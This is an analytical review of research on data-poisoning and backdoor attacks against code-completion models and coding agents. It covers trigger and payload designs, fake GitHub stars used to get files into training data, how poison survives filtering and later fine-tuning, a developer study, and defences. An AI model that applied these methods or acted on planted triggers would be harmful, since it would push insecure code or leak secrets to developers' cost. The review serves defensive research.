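In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues re-ran all three attacks with the set-up of the 2023 version, including its text trigger. For the Flask template weakness, SIMPLE led to at least one insecure suggestion on 21 or 22 of 40 prompts, COVERT on 7 to 11 and TROJANPUZZLE on 8 to 13, depending on the number of passes.

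Hiding the payload clearly hurt here, whereas COVERT had matched SIMPLE in the 2024 averages. The Flask payload may be unusually hard. In the first version of their own paper, Aghakhani and colleagues got 14 successes for SIMPLE, none for COVERT and 2 for TROJANPUZZLE after three passes. They attributed this to the payload's rarity, having found it only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path-traversal payload. A model that has rarely seen a call in real code may not learn to write it from documentation alone.

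Two further tests by Yan and colleagues only partly fit that explanation. In the first, the payload switches off certificate checks for web requests, which is common in public code. TROJANPUZZLE succeeded on 32 to 35 of 40 prompts, at least as many as SIMPLE. In the second, the payload opens a server to every network interface, and TROJANPUZZLE succeeded on only 4 to 7 prompts. The poisoned model often copied the network address without its quotation marks in that test, which made the code invalid. Counting those failures as successes would raise the range to 16–25.

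The same researchers then scanned the poisoned models' output and caught all the insecure code from SIMPLE, COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE, both with the original trigger and with its 2024 form. However well the poisoned file hides the payload, the model's suggestion must contain it in full, as working code, to be useful to the attacker. Yan and colleagues also point out that a developer could remove the hidden examples by stripping comments and documentation from the training files. However, models learn from comments what a piece of code is for, and stripping them would not stop the variant that Rubel and his co-authors tested, where the altered payload sits in code.

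Aghakhani and colleagues left the scanning of finished code out of their discussion of defences, arguing that a payload need not be insecure, as with the cloud company promoting its own libraries. The argument is sound, but every payload they tested was a known type of security fault, so they have not shown how well such a commercial attack would work. For those faults, they propose checking a model's suggestions before programmers see them.

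## How exposed assistants trained on GitHub data are

In the poisoning experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned files into the training set themselves and stopped once the payload appeared as a suggestion. For a real attack to succeed, the model's developer also has to collect the files and keep enough of them after filtering, the files' effect has to outlast any later training, and a programmer has to accept the suggestion. The overall risk can therefore be low even if one step has a high success rate.

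### Getting files into the training set

Some datasets include only popular repositories, and popularity is usually measured by how many GitHub users have starred a repository. Schuster and his co-authors noted that 600 stars put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python. Stars sell for about two dollars each, according to Rubel and colleagues, so 600 would cost roughly $1,200. They add that CodeParrot, StarCoder and The Stack, three well-known collections of public code, require no minimum number of stars.

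He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) estimated the scale of the trade in stars in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that kept starring the same repositories within short periods. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them. In July 2024, the peak month, repositories with such campaigns made up 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars.

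By January 2025, 90.42% of these repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of starred repositories. Of the repositories in question, 83.9% had been active for less than ten days, so a crawler would have had to reach them in that time. He and colleagues think most of the deleted repositories were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. But GitHub has less reason to take down a repository of tidy Python with a weak encryption mode, because it does no harm to people who visit it. He and colleagues also found malicious repositories that were still online after losing all their stars, and a dataset without a star threshold could include them.

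The developer's filters come next. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets past such filters, though for comments on web pages and not for code. They simulated the planting on stored copies of pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for form, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

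$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000.

The first factor hardly matters on GitHub, because someone who publishes a repository doesn't need to find a page with a comment section. The others could be higher or lower for code, because the filters are different. Removing near-duplicates made no difference in the comment experiment, where each comment sat on a different page, but it could weaken TROJANPUZZLE, which relies on near-identical copies. It still isn't a dependable barrier for code, because Rubel and colleagues built poison without such copies.

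Some developers also have a language model rewrite training text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims. An insecure call in otherwise normal code looks more like a claim than gibberish, so it would probably remain unless the rewriting model corrected it.

### How many poisoned files it takes

Aghakhani and his co-authors tripled the amount of clean data and found that 160 poisoned files stayed effective. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested at a much larger scale whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works as clean data grows. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion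 parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

The trigger was an invented marker that ordinary text does not contain, and the payload was gibberish. The clean data had no examples of the marker followed by normal text, so adding more of it did not contradict the poison. When the trigger is ordinary code, such as an `AES.new` call, every new batch of public code adds more examples that use CBC, and these do contradict the poison.

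In a large corpus, genuine examples of the code an attacker targets can easily outnumber poisoned ones. About one file in 2,800 suited the path-traversal test in the TrojanPuzzle paper, so a corpus of ten million files would contain some 3,600. If an attacker added 250 poisoned files, those files would make up about 6% of the relevant examples, and a model that simply matched frequencies would suggest the payload about that often.

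The finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples is more likely to carry over to a targeted attack, where the trigger, such as one company's licence header, appears in few clean files. Souly and colleagues did not test insecure code in either setting, but they tried a less destructive payload that makes GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German. The model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to do this more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The trigger was again added text that normal questions don't contain.

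Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for "backdooring code", and that earlier researchers found this harder than making a model produce gibberish.

### Surviving later training

Schuster et al. and Aghakhani et al. tested their models immediately after the poisoned training stage. Developers of current assistants usually train them further, first by fine-tuning on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The starting model may also come from another company. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Poison in Kimi K2.5's original training data would have to survive all of Cursor's later training to affect Composer 2.

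Training on clean data often weakens poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned the start of a Llama model's fine-tuning run, and about 100,000 clean examples then brought the attack's success close to zero. They also took a model from the open Pythia family (unrelated to the Pythia that Schuster attacked) that had been poisoned to answer in German. Training it to answer German questions in English nearly eliminated the effect, but that training taught the opposite of the poisoned behavior. A developer who doesn't know which call an attacker has chosen can't prepare a matching set of secure examples, although general training on secure code might cover it.

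Poison in pre-training data can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. At a model size of 4 billion parameters, attack@32 was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

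Like attack@10, this measure can be high even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. An independent 8% chance per attempt would give 93%. The result also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the command. Prose describing the behaviour gave the 92.7%, while sample conversations demonstrating it gave 3.2%. The poisoned files in the two code-completion papers demonstrate insecure code rather than describe a rule, so they may be closer to the less effective sample conversations. Hu and colleagues cite both papers and leave open whether insecure code fitted to each project would last as well as a memorised command.

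The evidence on model size conflicts. In the agent experiment, bigger models kept more of the poison, with attack@32 rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Choosing ECB over CBC is more like favouring Boeing over Airbus than like recalling a memorised command, because the poison changes which of two plausible continuations the model prefers. This is only a reason to doubt that bigger code-completion models keep more of the poison, since neither team tested code completion.

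Attackers who control the model itself can do better:

- Zhan and colleagues started with a coding model that obeyed the trigger every time. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 20% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% for one with 30 billion, and reinforcement learning changed little. When the attacker prepared the smaller model in advance to withstand later training, the attack still worked 76% of the time at the end.
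- In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the researchers designed a backdoor to withstand repeated fine-tuning and report that more than 99% of it persisted.
- Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used a code-formatting style as the trigger, so the victim's own habits activate the attack. A poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote code with improper input validation, the fault the TrojanPuzzle reviewers had asked about, in 95% of cases.

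The last result concerns model poisoning rather than poisoning through public code. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and then publishes it as a secure coding model. They trained the model in two rounds and generated about 120,000 scripts for the purpose. Their first attempt, fine-tuning on vulnerable code from open-source projects, worked poorly because the code was of low quality and did too many different things. An attacker who can only publish files can write better examples, but cannot control the training.

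### Whether programmers accept the payload

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh et al. (2023) recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a code-completion tool, another had a tool that wrote code from a description in English, and the third had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model that the researchers had poisoned with a method based on TrojanPuzzle, and they offered insecure code whenever a request contained the trigger. The developers did not know the tools were poisoned.

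The table shows how many developers wrote each kind of insecure code and, in brackets, how many of them took it from the tool's poisoned suggestion.

| Insecure code | Completion tool | Generation tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| Fixed encryption key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
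| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

Many developers with the completion tool began by looking for an example on the web. Some pasted it in, which never activated the tool, and others typed it out while ignoring the suggestions. Developers with the generation tool used it instead of searching the web, so its code became their starting point. One developer in the completion group had already chosen CBC but accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while fixing an unrelated error.

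All three people who accepted ECB from the completion tool were security specialists. The group included only four specialists, too few to show that expertise makes people careless, but the result doesn't support the hope that experts will catch the payload. Several specialists said they had focused on getting the code to work in the time available.

The study has no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an AI tool. In the SQL task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote vulnerable code, and the poisoned generation tool did not raise that number. The ECB result is stronger evidence that the poison had an effect, because only one developer without a tool chose ECB. The tasks were also short exercises outside the participants' normal jobs, and no colleague reviewed the code.

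Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students with some paid programming experience. Only three gave security as a reason for distrusting coding tools. In an email follow-up, 91.9% of respondents said they had not been familiar with poisoning attacks. Awareness may have improved since 2023, but a developer who knows about poisoning still has to notice the particular fault.

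### Real attacks and official positions

These experiments show what an attacker might achieve, but none follows an attack from a public repository to a product in use. Souly and colleagues state that they do not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. The fake-star campaigns show that people already manipulate GitHub on a large scale, but for other purposes. An attacker who spreads malware benefits as soon as someone runs it, while a poisoner may wait a year for a model that might not have learned the payload.

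Even if no cases had been reported, that would be weak evidence of safety, because an insecure suggestion looks the same whether someone planted it or the model learned it from old code. To prove an attack, an investigator would have to find the files in the training data and show that they changed the model's suggestions and that their author intended this. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data. The difficulty of detecting an attack is not evidence that one has happened.

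Developers and public bodies treat the threat as credible. OpenAI's researchers did so as early as the Codex paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* summarises a study that found poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents regardless of model size. It says such attacks may be more feasible than people had believed and that more work on defences is essential.

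Anthropic says that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their data into a training set, not by the number of documents they could insert. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage depends on the defender recognising the poison, so it is strongest against a plain `MODE_ECB` call and weaker against COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE.

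### Code that an assistant reads while it works

Besides completing the line a programmer is typing, an agent opens files, searches the web, reads bug reports and runs commands. Other assistants retrieve existing code and add it to the prompt. In both cases, planted code can reach the model even if the model was never trained on it. Tran and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and co-authors (not the fine-pruning team) in which poisoned examples in the prompt led models to write vulnerable code.

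Planting a file for the assistant to retrieve avoids most of the obstacles described above. The attacker needs only one file that the assistant reads, and neither the filters on the training data nor the millions of clean files in it offer much protection. However, this attack is easier to stop than training-data poisoning, because a planted file has no further effect once the assistant can't retrieve it, while a payload learned in training stays until the developer retrains or repairs the model.

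Two studies from October 2026 combine both routes. In each, the model has already learned the payload, and the trigger appears in what it reads while working. Zhan and colleagues showed that a comment in a project's code can make a backdoored coding agent try to send out secret data. Hu and colleagues found that a rare string in material given to the agent, such as a log or a support ticket, can activate poison from pre-training, though much less often than the file path did.

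Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures can stop an agent from running an attacker's script, but writing `MODE_ECB` into a file is an ordinary edit that needs no special permission, so someone still has to check the code.
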